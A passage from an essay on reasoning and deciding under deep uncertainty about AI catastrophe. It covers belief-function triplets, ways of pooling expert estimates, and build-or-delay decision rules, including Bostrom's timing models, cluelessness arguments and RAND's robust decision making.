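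If these were their real opinions, both groups would see equally little evidence for catastrophe but disagree about the evidence against it. A minister would then learn little from another review of the case for catastrophe, and should instead ask the sceptics what reassures them.

Lohn offers the triplets only as a mathematical possibility, and the participants' comments suggest that their Beliefs did differ. The concerned group pointed out that more intelligent species had driven less intelligent ones extinct, while the sceptics thought that sweeping changes tend to be slow. Lohn infers that C was high for the concerned group and N was high for the sceptics. The concerned group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps, but nobody asked either group a question that would measure its ignorance.

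Lohn therefore wants policymakers to keep asking for a probability, but also to ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. These are good questions even if no one turns the answers into triplets.

### Combining two experts

Suppose one expert is 15% certain of catastrophe and another is 20% certain, and both are certain of no catastrophe for the rest. Their triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. An analyst who treats them as independent sources multiplies their figures:

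Both expect catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03

Both expect none: 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68

They conflict: 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.29

Under Dempster's rule, the analyst discards the conflict and divides the other figures by 1 − 0.29 = 0.71, so that they add up to 1 again. Belief and Plausibility are then both 0.042. Under Yager's rule, the analyst counts the conflict as ignorance, so the combined triplet is [0.03, 0.68, 0.29], with a Belief of 0.03 and a Plausibility of 0.32.

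Combining 15% and 20% gives 4.2%, which is lower than either estimate. Bayes' theorem gives the same answer if both experts started at 50%, because each must then have found evidence against catastrophe, and two independent sets of such evidence are stronger than one. If both had started at 10%, each would have found evidence for catastrophe, and the combined probability would be about 28%. The triplets do not record the experts' starting probabilities.

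The result also depends on what the analyst does with the remaining 85% and 80%. Lohn works through several possibilities. In one, the analyst considers each expert only 30% reliable and moves 70% of each triplet into ignorance. When both experts have judged the same evidence, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, which here means taking the geometric mean of their figures and rescaling.

| Assumption about the two experts | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
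|---|---|---|---|
| The rest is ignorance | Dempster or Yager | 0.32 | 1 |
| The rest is certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| The rest is certainty of no catastrophe | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| As above, but each is 30% reliable | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| As above, but each is 30% reliable | Yager | 0.076 | 0.59 |
| 30% reliable, with shared evidence | Logarithmic pooling | 0.052 | 0.75 |

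The same two opinions can therefore produce a Belief from 3% to 32%, depending on the rule used to combine them. Lohn admits that having several rules with "strange and varied outcomes" is an important shortcoming. Experts on AI risk have mostly read the same papers, so pooling their opinions will usually be more appropriate than using a rule that assumes independent sources.

Dempster's rule gives its strangest results when experts disagree sharply, as the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh showed. In a version of his example, one expert assigns 99% to AI systems seizing power and 1% to a war fought with AI. The other assigns 99% to no catastrophe and 1% to the war. The war is the only outcome both experts consider possible, so the combined Belief in it is 100%, although both thought it very unlikely. Under Yager's rule, Belief in the war is 0.01%, and the remaining 99.99% is assigned to ignorance.

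### Does a triplet imply a probability?

Lohn's formula for converting triplets to single probabilities fails in some simple cases. An expert with [0.25, 0, 0.75] has some evidence for catastrophe and none against it, but mostly doesn't know. The formula gives 0.25/0.25 = 1, so this expert would be certain of catastrophe. For someone who is completely ignorant, with [0, 0, 1], it gives 0/0, which is undefined.

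In a footnote, Lohn describes ignorance as effectively a uniform prior of 0.5, which suggests splitting it evenly between catastrophe and no catastrophe. The expert's probability of catastrophe would then be 0.25 + 0.375 = 0.625. The even split is more sensible, but it contradicts the formula in the same footnote. It would also give the sceptics a probability of about 25% and the concerned group about 50%, reducing the 250-fold gap between them to twofold.

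The formula's answer can be very unstable even when it is believable. For example, the triplet [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] gives a probability of 25%. If the expert moves 0.002 from ignorance to certainty of catastrophe, the probability doubles to 50%, although hardly anyone could notice so small a change in their own opinion. An analyst who needs a probability as well as a triplet should ask the expert for it separately.

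### What Pearl objects to

Lohn quotes the computer scientist Judea Pearl's remark that Belief and Plausibility "offer a rich language for describing the evidence gathered". In *Reasoning with Belief Functions*, Pearl (1990) immediately qualifies this remark, saying that the methods for combining evidence cannot make use of this richness and that simpler methods based on likelihoods challenge them.

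Pearl interprets Belief as the probability that the evidence proves a claim, which can be very different from the probability that the claim is true. An engineer deciding whether to replace a part wants to know how likely it is to be faulty, even if nobody could prove it. Sometimes, though, the probability of proof is the relevant one. *Re: Bayesian Networks and Belief Functions* (Pearl, 1999) gives the example of a teacher who will talk his way out of any Tuesday class he can avoid, and who wants to know how likely it is that the timetable will leave no alternative to his teaching on Tuesday.

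A minister deciding about AI is more like the engineer. Hardly anyone thinks present evidence could prove that alignment will fail or that it will succeed, so if experts took the definitions literally, nearly all would report a Belief close to 0 and a Plausibility close to 1, whatever they expected to happen.

Acting on Belief can also lead to foolish choices. In Pearl's example, Mary has made either a ham or a turkey sandwich. Peter will toss a coin and guess ham if it lands heads and turkey if it lands tails, and Paul wins $1,000 if Peter is right. Paul reasonably thinks he has a 50% chance, but his Belief that he will win is 0, because neither heads nor tails guarantees a win while the filling is unknown. If Mary told him it was ham, heads would guarantee a win and his Belief would rise to 1/2. The same would happen with tails if she said turkey. If Paul acted on Belief, he might therefore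 pay to learn the filling, even though knowing it can't improve his chances. The passer-by with the painted coin had the opposite problem, because she might pay to avoid free information.

Pearl's other main objection is that ignorance can disappear when it should not. One of three prisoners is guilty, and each is equally likely to be. The first asks the jailer to name an innocent man among the other two, and the jailer names the second. If the first prisoner is guilty, the jailer could have named either man, and nobody knows how he would choose. The probability that the first prisoner is guilty could therefore be anything from 0 to 1/2. Dempster's rule instead gives a Belief and a Plausibility of exactly 1/2, even though the way the jailer chooses is still unknown.

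Something similar would happen to her range for alignment failure, which a worrying test result with a likelihood ratio of 3 moved to "14% to 56%". Pearl translates evidence that supports a claim to degree d into a likelihood ratio of 1/(1 − d), so a ratio of 3 corresponds to the triplet [2/3, 0, 1/3]. If she combines this with her [0.05, 0.70, 0.25] by Dempster's rule, she gets 41% to 56%. The top is the same, but the bottom is much too high, because the rule turns two thirds of her ignorance into support for failure.

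Pearl's translation suggests a safer use for triplets. An expert can describe a piece of evidence as [0.25, 0, 0.75], and a listener can convert that into a likelihood ratio of 1/0.75, or 4/3. If his credence in failure was 10%, this ratio would raise it to about 13%. The expert could apply the same ratio to both ends of her range.

Lohn concedes that asking for Belief and Plausibility is still an attempt "to quantify the unknowable". Analysts may be worse at these estimates than at probabilities, which they have practised for longer, or they may be better if judging a source's reliability is easier than judging its claims. Nobody can test which is true without observing many catastrophes. Lohn mainly aims to improve communication and hopes that familiar words will help.

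The familiar words could also mislead. A minister who hears that catastrophe has a Plausibility of 0.9985 may think the speaker expects it, when the speaker only means there is almost no evidence against it. Lohn notes that such alarming figures may lead to more aggressive policy, which would be reasonable only if governments should act on dangers they cannot rule out.

A triplet can represent ignorance about whether a catastrophe will happen, but not the possibility of kinds of events that nobody has imagined. In *Sherlock Holmes Doesn't Play Dice*, Fioretti (2023) argues that an extended version of the theory, unlike ordinary probability, can express the fear of such events. The researcher who had thought only of bugs and concealment could then assign some weight to possibilities not on her list, but she would find that weight as hard to update as "something else".

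### A range for each premise

Many arguments for AI catastrophe depend on several premises that must all be true. If someone gives each of six premises a probability of 0.6 to 0.9, assuming the earlier ones are true, the probability that all six are true ranges from 0.6⁶ to 0.9⁶, or about 5% to 53%.

Although the range is wide, a minister can use it to see what researchers would have to find to move all of it below or above one in six, the threshold in the deployment example. If they could study only one of the six premises, they would have to show that its probability was at most 28% to bring the whole range below the threshold. No finding about a single premise could bring the whole range above it, because even if one premise became certain, the bottom of the range would be only 0.6⁵, or about 8%.

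The range is too wide if the six probabilities cannot all be at their lowest or highest together. Suppose they vary independently, and each is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.6 and 0.9. Their product will then be between 11% and 27% about nine times in ten. She may reject the assumption that all values in the range are equally likely, for the same reason she rejected spreading credence evenly over the bent coin's possible biases. And if one general attitude, such as trust in AI companies, affects all six estimates, they may well be high or low together, in which case the full range is appropriate.

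If one premise is true, another may also become less likely. For example, if alignment turns out to be extremely hard, early failures might discourage companies from deploying their systems. A high probability for "alignment is hard" would then go with a lower one for "companies deploy anyway", so multiplying the highest figure for each would exaggerate the risk.

Another mistake is to treat one unknown quantity as two. Suppose someone thinks the probability that alignment is hard is between 20% and 80%, and puts the probability of catastrophe at 15% if it is hard and 2% if it is not. The overall probability of catastrophe is then between 4.6% and 12.4%. If she instead lets the probabilities of "hard" and "not hard" vary separately between 20% and 80%, she gets 3.4% to 13.6%. That range is too wide because the two probabilities must add up to 100%, and at its ends they add up to 40% and 160%.

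A chain of premises covers only one way a catastrophe could happen. Any other way would add to the total risk, so the top of the range for one chain is not an upper limit on the risk from AI.

### A distribution over levels of risk

Bates's *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* gives a full distribution instead of a range, showing how likely each level of risk is. Bates, who has a background in health economics, entered the essay in a contest that the Future Fund, a philanthropy, ran to check its own estimates of AI risk.

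Bates asked 42 people, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert, to give probabilities for six premises adapted from a 2021 report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. The premises included "alignment is hard" and "an AI system gains enough power to disempower humanity permanently". Multiplying the average answers gave an 18.7% probability of catastrophe. Bates then picked one respondent's answer at random for each premise, multiplied the six answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used the same method to study why we see no signs of alien civilisations.

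Low answers have a large effect in such a calculation. Four steps of 60% and one of 10% multiply to about 1.3%, and adding a sixth step of 100% would not raise that. About half of the simulated worlds had a risk below 3%, while about 5% had a risk of at least 50%. As a summary, Bates took the geometric mean of the odds, which gave 1.6%, and concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is low.

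Critics objected that someone deciding whether to take a bet needs the ordinary average. For the engineer torn between 2% and 18% of training runs going wrong, that average was 10%, whereas the geometric mean of the odds gives about 6%. If he charged $0.07 for a ticket that pays $1 when a run fails, he would expect to lose $0.03 per ticket. In Bates's results, the worlds with a risk of at least 50% contribute at least 2.5 percentage points to the average, so 1.6% cannot be the right probability for betting. Bates puts the ordinary average at perhaps 15%.

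Bates accepts that people can argue about which average to use, but thinks the distribution matters more than any average. This is true if the minister can find out which kind of world we live in before deciding. Bates suggests that people might give up many of AI's economic benefits in a high-risk world, while in a low-risk one they could treat AI much as they now treat natural pandemics. But if the minister has to choose at once whether to deploy, only the distribution's average matters to anyone who maximises expected utility.

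Calling the simulated results "worlds" is also a problem, because they come from differences between respondents, and each simulation mixes answers from several people. Suppose an optimist gives 20% to each of six premises and a pessimist gives 90%. The optimist's overall probability is almost zero and the pessimist's is 53%, so their average is about 27%. If we instead pick each answer at random from one of the two, the average falls to 2.8%. The risk is below 3% in 89% of the simulated worlds, and most of those worlds match neither person's opinion.

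Bates acknowledges that the method fails when the answers are correlated. When asked directly for the probability of the whole chain, respondents gave an average of 23.2%, so it would be wrong to tell a minister that they believed the risk was 1.6%. The survey is more useful for finding where people disagree. On average, the experts put the probability of an AI system gaining enough power to disempower humanity at 76%, compared with 57% for all respondents, and Bates thinks this difference explains most of the gap between their overall estimates.

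### Describing the model instead of the world

An expert can also explain the reasoning behind their probability of catastrophe without giving the number. Richard Ngo's *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms* (2023) recommends this for conversations between people who disagree about how well anyone can predict the future. Ngo had debated AI risk with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks catastrophe is very likely, and felt that arguments about confidence kept distracting them from discussing AI itself.

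Ngo thinks such people follow different norms. Under inside-view norms, people report what their model of the world implies. Under Knightian norms, they first adjust for the possibility that the model has gaps they can't identify. For example, someone who can't imagine any future in which humans and aliens cooperate might still give cooperation a probability of 10% or 30% because the subject is so poorly understood.

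If a speaker following inside-view norms says the risk from AI is 90%, a listener following Knightian norms may hear a claim to know the future almost perfectly. They then argue about whether anyone could know that much. Ngo advises the speaker to say "I see vanishingly few plausible paths by which we survive", which the two can discuss even if they disagree about prediction. Any direct claim about the world should hold whether the speaker adjusts their inside view a little or a lot, as with "we're probably all going to die". Any number should come with a warning that it describes the speaker's inside view.

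In an endnote, Ngo suggests that the best numerical format is probably "X% true, Y% false, Z% Knightian uncertainty", which is very close to Lohn's triplet. Ngo says people usually add Z to "false" when they think the burden of proof lies with those who say "true". This makes an unfamiliar danger look less probable simply because those who warn of it are expected to prove it. Another analyst could add Z to "true" and make the same danger look much more probable.

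One commenter replied that the disagreement is often about how to reason, so better wording won't remove it. Another pointed out that doubting a pessimistic model is not always a reason for optimism, because the effect of the doubt depends on what the person would believe without the model. Suppose someone's model gives a 90% risk, and she thinks the model has a 30% chance of being wrong. Her overall credence is 78% if she would otherwise put the risk at 50%, and 64.5% if she would otherwise put it at 5%.

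A minister can learn more about which assumptions to question from Ngo's format than from "90%". But "vanishingly few paths" does not show whether the risk is above or below one in six, and it could prove as ambiguous as the "fair chance" that President Kennedy heard about Cuba. A third commenter suggested giving a number and the conditions under which it would no longer apply. An expert might say "90%, if running these systems stays cheap enough for thousands of copies to do research at once". The minister can then ask other experts about the cost and watch whether it changes. Ngo replied that the deepest uncertainty is about whether the expert's concepts will be relevant at all, and nobody can write a condition for every way they might not be.

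## What does each decision rule recommend on building or delaying advanced AI?

The minister has to choose no matter how the experts report the risk. The earlier deployment example had only two options, but governments and companies can also wait while researchers work on the problem. The invented example below compares building a very powerful AI system now, delaying it for research, and never building it. Let p be the probability that alignment is hard.

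| Option | If alignment is easy | If alignment is hard | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | +100 | −1,000 | 100 − 1,100p |
| Delay for research | +80 | −400 | 80 − 480p |
| Never build | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If alignment is easy, delay lowers the payoff by 20 because people get the benefits later. If it is hard, delay helps but doesn't guarantee success. For instance, the average payoff is −400 if the research has a five-in-nine chance of succeeding, which yields +80, and otherwise fails, which yields −1,000.

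Building beats delaying when p is below 20/620, or about 3.2%. Delaying beats never building when p is below 80/480, or one in six.

| p | Build now | Delay | Never build |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 89 | 75.2 | 0 |
| 2% | 78 | 70.4 | 0 |
| 4% | 56 | 60.8 | 0 |
| 10% | −10 | 32 | 0 |
| 15% | −65 | 8 | 0 |
| 30% | −230 | −64 | 0 |

Someone with a precise credence can read the answer from the table. He builds if his credence is 2% and delays if it is 10%. The 10% doesn't have to be very accurate, because he would still delay at 4% or 16%.

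### The same choice with a range

With a range, the answer depends on the decision rule and on where the range ends.

| Rule | 1% to 30% | 5% to 30% | 4% to 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximality | Any of the three | Delay or never build | Delay |
| Maximin expected utility | Never build | Never build | Delay |
| Minimax regret | Delay | Never build | Delay |

If her range is 1% to 30%, each option is best under some probability function in her credal set, so maximality permits all three. Maximin compares the figures for 30% and recommends never building. Minimax regret recommends delaying, because that falls at most 64 short of the best option, while building now could fall 230 short and never building 89. Under the Hurwicz rule, the recommendation depends on the weight she gives the best case. She should never build if the weight is below about 0.46, delay if it is between about 0.46 and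 0.92, and build now if it is higher.

Raising the bottom of the range from 1% to 5% rules out building under maximality, since delay is now better under every function. It also changes her choice under minimax regret from delaying to never building, even though she has become surer only that alignment is not very easy. Never building can now fall at most 56 short of the best option, because she has ruled out the cases most favorable to building, while delay can still fall 64 short.

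If the probability ranges from 4% to 15%, delay is best under every function. She and he will therefore both choose delay, and neither needs a more exact probability.

The thresholds also show what evidence would help someone whose range is 1% to 30%. A worrying test result that is four times as probable if alignment is hard as if it is easy would widen the range to about 4% to 63%, but still rule out building now, leaving the other two options. A reassuring result that is three times as probable if alignment is easy would instead narrow the original range to about 0.3% to 12.5% and rule out never building.

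### What if never building is dangerous too?

In the example, maximin favours never building because that option is worth 0 whatever happens. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that the world without superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) is not safe either. About 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, and new technologies other than AI may threaten humanity's survival. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette.

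Suppose that never building could be worth anything from 0 down to −100, depending on how dangerous the world becomes without advanced AI. With a probability range of 1% to 30%, the lowest expected utilities are −230 for building, −64 for delaying and −100 for never building, so maximin now recommends delay. Applying the rule requires first deciding what the worst case of each option is, and both people who want to build AI and people who want to stop it can describe frightening ones.

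Bostrom's simplest model compares life expectancies. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cured ageing and kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. Launching it with a probability x of killing everyone therefore raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the threshold would be one in three. Her whole range, even up to 30%, is below both figures. On these values, she and he agree that launching is better than never launching, and the width of her range makes no difference.

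It matters more when they can choose the date. In Bostrom's next model, research reduces the initial risk p₀ at a steady rate r, while people die at a yearly rate of m₀ = 1/40 before a successful launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after it. The best time to wait is

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. Suppose research cuts the risk by 10% of its current level each year, so that r is about 0.105. If the initial risk is 10%, the first year of research lowers it by only 1 percentage point, while about 2.5% of people die waiting, so the model recommends launching at once. It recommends waiting about 8 months if the initial risk is 20%, 4.5 years if it is 30%, and 9 years if it is 50%. For someone whose range is 5% to 30%, the best delay is therefore anything from none to 4.5 years.

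In this model, launching early is also better when research is very slow, because waiting then reduces the risk only slightly. If research cut the risk by only 1% of its level each year, launching immediately would be best even at an initial risk of 50%.

Bostrom adds several complications, including a period of fast safety research once a capable system exists and researchers can study it directly. This often makes a short pause at that stage worthwhile, a strategy Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Another version adds safety tests. The decision-maker starts by treating seven initial risks, from 1% to 99%, as equally likely, for an average of 50%. The probability of failing a test equals the risk at the time, so a single pass would alone lower the average to about 20%. She would object to the even spread over seven levels, as she did with the bent coin. Bostrom also notes that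 such tests usually can't distinguish a risk of 10% from one of 20%. In the invented example, a decision-maker would delay at 10% and never build at 20%.

The thresholds are high mainly because Bostrom's models count only people alive now, leaving out everyone who would never be born if humanity died out. Bostrom says the analysis does not support any particular policy. In the online discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, he says this way of counting may be part of a more plausible view, but he does not endorse it as a complete one. A critic in that discussion expected people to cite the paper as general support for speeding up AI anyway. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads it as an argument for acceleration, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances.

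Life expectancy also doesn't show who gains and who loses. In a footnote, Bostrom allows x to stand for the expected share of the population that dies. A launch certain to kill 96% of people and give the rest 1,400 years would then raise the average to 56 years. Bostrom answers that the simple model was meant only to show when life expectancy goes up, not that such a risk is acceptable.

Still, the conclusion that a large risk might be worth taking does not depend entirely on leaving out later generations. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) compares the risk of launching with the other dangers humanity faces while it waits. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent became a rational gamble for humanity, and found that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even larger risks.

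### What if delay makes things worse?

The example also assumes that delay reduces the harm if alignment is hard. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could increase the harm instead. A government might stop its careful developers while less careful ones elsewhere carry on, or exempt the military, so that work continues with less outside scrutiny. Countries might accuse one another of cheating. If a pause covered the training of new models but chips and algorithms kept improving, developers could have far more unused computing power when it ended. AI might then advance suddenly, before people had a chance to get used to intermediate systems. A pause that came too early could also make people less willing to accept one later, when it would help more.

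Suppose, then, that the result of delay if alignment is hard could be anything from −400 to −1,100. The last figure is worse than building at once, perhaps because of a race that begins when the delay ends. Her range for p is still 4% to 15%, where delay used to win under every function. Now, if the figure is −1,100, the expected utility of delay is

80 − 1,180p

which is below that of building by 20 + 80p, whatever p is. If the figure is −400, delay is better than building across her whole range. Maximality therefore permits both. It also permits never building, because at a p of 15% both of the other options can have negative expected utility.

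Narrowing her range for p would not help much. Even if she knew that p was exactly 10%, delay could be worth anywhere from 42 more than building to 28 less. She would also have to learn whether delay's bad outcome was better or worse than −820, and she might learn nothing about how rival governments would behave from alignment research alone.

He has to answer the same question, but he can use an average. If he treats every figure from −400 to −1,100 as equally likely, the average is −750. At a p of 10%, delay is then worth −3, building −10 and never building 0. He now prefers never to build, although he thought delay was clearly best before he considered that it might backfire. If he puts the average at −600, delay is worth 12 and he prefers it again. He gets a definite recommendation each time, but it depends on how he estimates the politics of a pause, and he can hardly defend that estimate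 to anyone who doubts it.

Suppose both complications apply, with p ranging from 1% to 30%, a utility as low as −1,100 for delaying if alignment is hard, and a utility as low as −300 for never building. The lowest expected utilities are then −230 for building now, −274 for delaying and −300 for never building. Maximin therefore recommends building now, even though it is the most cautious of the rules.

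### Not knowing which way a policy pushes

The pause example in *Should you go with your best guess?* has the same structure. DiGiovanni mentions 45% to 65% as a possible range for the probability that a pause would reduce the risk. If a helpful pause would lower the risk by as much as a harmful one would raise it, and we value that change at 1 unit, then supporting a pause has an expected value between −0.1 and +0.3, and opposing it has an expected value between −0.3 and +0.1. Maximality permits supporting the pause, opposing it, or doing neither.

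One critic has pointed out that maximality treats this range as if it contained only its two endpoints, so the fact that most of the range lies above 50% doesn't affect her choice. This is a fair objection to the rule, but not to the range. Under minimax regret, for example, she would support the pause, since that could fall at most 0.2 short of the best option, compared with 0.3 for doing nothing and 0.6 for opposing it. But minimax regret favors the pause only because the example makes the help and the harm equally large.

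The essay lists other efforts to reduce AI risk that might increase it. Research that advances alignment more than it advances AI in general could still be harmful if alignment requires many steps in sequence, because the research would leave less time for them. Methods for controlling AI systems that aren't fully trusted could speed up a race between companies more than they help with alignment. Public tests of what models can do could help companies improve their models more than they help governments make policy. In each case, people mostly agree about the immediate effect but disagree about the later ones.

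### Malaria nets and the far future

Mogensen (2019) argues in *Maximal cluelessness* that the same difficulty affects much more ordinary decisions, such as which of two charities to give to if you want to do as much good as possible. The Make-A-Wish Foundation grants wishes to seriously ill children for about $7,500 each on average. The Against Malaria Foundation distributes bed nets and, according to the charity evaluator GiveWell, saved the life of a young child for about $4,500. Effective altruists, who try to use evidence to do the most good, think the Against Malaria Foundation is the obvious choice.

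The answer is obvious if we compare only the immediate effects. But saving children's lives may also change the size of a population, and studies disagree about how much parents respond by having fewer children. A larger population might put more strain on natural resources, or produce more inventions. Healthier children may speed up economic growth. All of these could slightly raise or lower the risk of human extinction, and Mogensen thinks nobody has good evidence about the total effect.

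Small changes in that risk matter a great deal if all future lives count equally. Mogensen cites Bostrom's estimate that lowering the probability of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives, which implies at least 10¹⁶ future lives. If there are 10¹⁶ future lives, a donation that saved one child but raised the probability of extinction by one in 10¹⁶ would do no good on balance.

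If her evidence is as poor as Mogensen suggests, at least one probability function in her credal set will rank the wish charity higher and at least one will rank the malaria charity higher. Maximality then permits either donation. Mogensen admits that nobody can prove her credal set should be this wide, and relies on the strong intuition that the long-term effects are very hard to judge. E-admissibility also permits either donation when there are only two charities, but it could be stricter with more options. For example, if someone's main worry about bed nets is population growth, paying for family planning might be better than granting a wish, although its long-term effects are also uncertain.

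Giving to projects aimed directly at the far future, including work on the dangers of AI, doesn't clearly solve the problem, because nobody can observe whether such a project improved the world a thousand years later. Mogensen therefore doubts that people who want to do the most good would be obliged to support these projects. Mogensen does not insist that maximality is correct and is inclined to believe the effective altruists' usual conclusions, but knows of no decision theory that supports those conclusions while taking the uncertainty seriously.

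### Is the rule too permissive?

The philosopher David Thorstad and Mogensen have argued elsewhere that such results are a reason to reject the beliefs that lead to them. If wide ranges make it permissible to ignore malaria, perhaps nobody should have such ranges. DiGiovanni replies that this is motivated reasoning, because wanting a recommendation is not evidence about the far future. That is a good defense of wide ranges, but not of maximality. The minister who asked for advice on a pause still needs some way to choose, and maximality will permit almost every AI policy when it is unclear whether the policy would help or harm.

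A decision-maker can avoid the problem of cluelessness by estimating the total value of each option and choosing the highest. *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility* (Lewis 2023) recounts that Hilary Greaves called this the sceptical response and that Mogensen calls it naive. Lewis explains the feeling of cluelessness as a sign that a credence would move easily with new evidence, as with the lopsided tennis match. On that account, the recommendation would still be worth following, but new evidence would be likely to change it.

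DiGiovanni suggests that she can use other moral reasons to choose among the permitted options. Many moral views include a duty to work against serious wrongs that are happening now, such as factory farming, or forbid certain acts whatever their consequences. In the AI example, she might refuse to build because the people exposed to the danger never agreed to it, which is a reason that does not depend on p. But a duty to prevent a future catastrophe would not help her decide about a pause, since she doesn't know whether a pause would prevent one.

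Another proposal is to leave out the effects she cannot judge. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) develops two ways to do this. The bottom-up version sets aside everyone for whom it is indeterminate which option is better, then adds up the effects on everyone else (Impartial Partially, *Bottom-Up Bracketing*, 2026). The top-down version looks for the largest groups for which the comparison has a definite answer. If the children who get bed nets clearly benefit and the effect on everyone else is indeterminate, the bottom-up version favours the malaria charity.

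Bottom-up bracketing works less well for AI. A delay has uncertain effects on most living people, because it might save them from a catastrophe or cause one. The clearest exceptions are people who will die before the delay ends. Building now gives them a chance of a cure, and they have little to lose unless the risk is very high. Bottom-up bracketing could therefore base the decision on their interests alone and recommend building at once. Their interests deserve serious weight, but it would be odd for them to decide the question just because everyone else's interests are harder to judge.

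Maximality causes much less trouble with local goals. Someone who doesn't want to be hit by a car should use the pavement, because no sensible probability function makes walking blindly in the road safer. DiGiovanni concludes that the trouble comes from the aim of improving the whole future, not from the rule. A minister could likewise judge whether a particular safeguard reduces break-ins by this year's AI agents without working out its effects over the next thousand years.

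One critic replied that people can't draw a clear line between the two kinds of goal. Nobody can list every way a sandwich might kill them, so even eating lunch depends on assuming that the missing possibilities are unimportant. The difference seems to be one of degree, but it is large. People have eaten billions of sandwiches and understand digestion fairly well, but they have no comparable experience of ending a worldwide pause in AI development.

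### Do the unknown effects cancel out?

If unknown effects were as likely to be good as bad, people could ignore them. The philosophers' standard examples support this for many everyday acts. According to a story that Mogensen retells, a boy named Johann Kühberger saved the young Adolf Hitler from drowning in the Danube. Any drowning child might grow up to do great harm or to prevent it, but a rescuer has no particular reason to expect one over the other, so the possibilities balance and the rescuer can ignore them and save the child.

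Tyler Cowen and Dale Dorsey have argued that unforeseeable effects are very likely to cancel out when we compare two actions. Greaves disputes this, and distinguishes such everyday cases from ones where people have specific reasons on both sides. The reasons to expect that a pause would give more time for research differ in kind from the reasons to expect that it would lead to a race. Nothing shows that they are equally strong, so anyone who assumes they cancel is giving them equal weight without evidence. If they did balance exactly, any small extra reason would settle whether to pause, and hardly anyone thinks it would.

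He can estimate the total effect and accept whatever small positive or negative number results, so he doesn't need the effects to cancel exactly. He only needs to believe that his estimate is slightly better than a guess. She doubts even that, because a systematic bias could make his intuitions about the far future worse than a guess.

This dispute is far from settled. In June 2026, Tremlett and Aldred's *Announcing* opened an essay competition on DiGiovanni's argument, offering up to $50,000 for an entry that solved the problem or decisively refuted the argument.

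### Tiny probabilities of vast stakes

A precise credence always gives him a recommendation, but that recommendation need not rest on anything he knows. When he compares the charities, the child's life can affect the answer only if his estimate of the malaria charity's effect on extinction is accurate to about one part in 10¹⁶. His choice will depend almost entirely on whether that tiny number is positive or negative.

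The invented AI example can go wrong in the same way. At a p of 2%, building has an expected utility 7.6 higher than delaying. Suppose the decision maker also counts the whole future of humanity and values it at 10 billion on the same scale. If someone persuades him that building now has an extra one in a billion chance of destroying that future, the expected utility of building falls by 10 and he delays. If someone else persuades him that delaying has an extra two in a billion chance of doing so, he builds. Existing forecasting records can hardly show whether 1% or 0.01% is the better estimate of a rare danger, so they can't help him judge differences of one or two in a billion.

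Using a range of probabilities does not protect her. Under maximality, a few such possibilities on each side will make every option permissible. Under maximin, her choice will depend on the most alarming probability function she has not ruled out, however little evidence there is for it.

He could limit the stakes, for example by counting only people alive now, as Bostrom's models do, or by holding that extra lives add less and less value once there are enough of them. Both are moral judgements that many people reject, and neither follows from having precise credences.

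Some arguments about AI risk do not depend on tiny probabilities. If a decision-maker values the whole future at 10 billion units and thinks that research during a delay would cut the chance of losing it from 10% to 5%, delaying gains 500 million units in expected value, and effects with a one-in-a-billion probability hardly matter. The choice then depends on whether delay would cut the risk or whether a race would push it above 10%.

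## How are AI policies designed when no probability is agreed?

So far the minister has had to choose among fixed options: build, delay or never build. When people can't agree on the probability that alignment fails, changing the options can help. For example, a government could delay but promise to resume if certain tests go well, or let developers build while it prepares to stop them. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, developed a systematic way to design such policies, called robust decision making.

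### Looking for the futures where a policy fails

Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) demonstrate the method in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, applying it to economic growth and pollution in the twenty-first century. They listed the actions governments could take, the uncertain factors governments could not control, the measures different people would use to judge the results, and how actions and events might produce those results. A simple computer model turned each combination into a possible future. They did not use the model to make predictions. They advise analysts to include doubtful futures, because including an impossible future harms the analysis less than leaving out a possible one.

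They then calculated each policy's regret, or shortfall from the best policy, in each future. They call a policy robust if its regret is small across a wide range of futures and value systems. This is close to minimax regret, but after finding the policy with the smallest maximum regret, the analysts also look at the futures where it does badly and try to improve it.

They first tried a policy that speeds up the fall in pollution per unit of output by 1 percentage point a year. It did badly in many futures if one cared about the environment or about poor countries, and no other fixed increase did well everywhere. They then tried a target for limiting pollution, with governments adjusting their policies each year to meet it. A computer search found futures in which meeting the target was so expensive that it wrecked the economies of poor countries, so they added a safety valve that relaxes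 the target if the cost exceeds 1% of a region's output.

The policy with the safety valve had high regret in only 51 of 2,278 futures. In the worst of these, people were extremely sensitive to pollution, and relaxing the target led to epidemics. Lempert and colleagues could have revised the policy again, perhaps by adding public health measures, but their model was too simple to include them. Instead they calculated how likely the 51 futures would have to be, compared with the others, before a stricter policy became the better choice. They needed probabilities only at this step, and only for that group of futures.

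### The same steps for the deployment example

In the invented AI example, delay was worth −400 on average if alignment was hard, because research succeeded five times in nine and developers built the system either way. Suppose instead that developers build after the delay only if the system passes tests. If the tests reliably reveal failure, the disaster never happens, and the average rises from −400 to about 44. If the tests miss the problem, the average stays at −400. The table shows the regret of each policy, assuming the tests never reject a safe system.

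| Policy | Alignment is easy | Hard, and tests reveal failure | Hard, and tests miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
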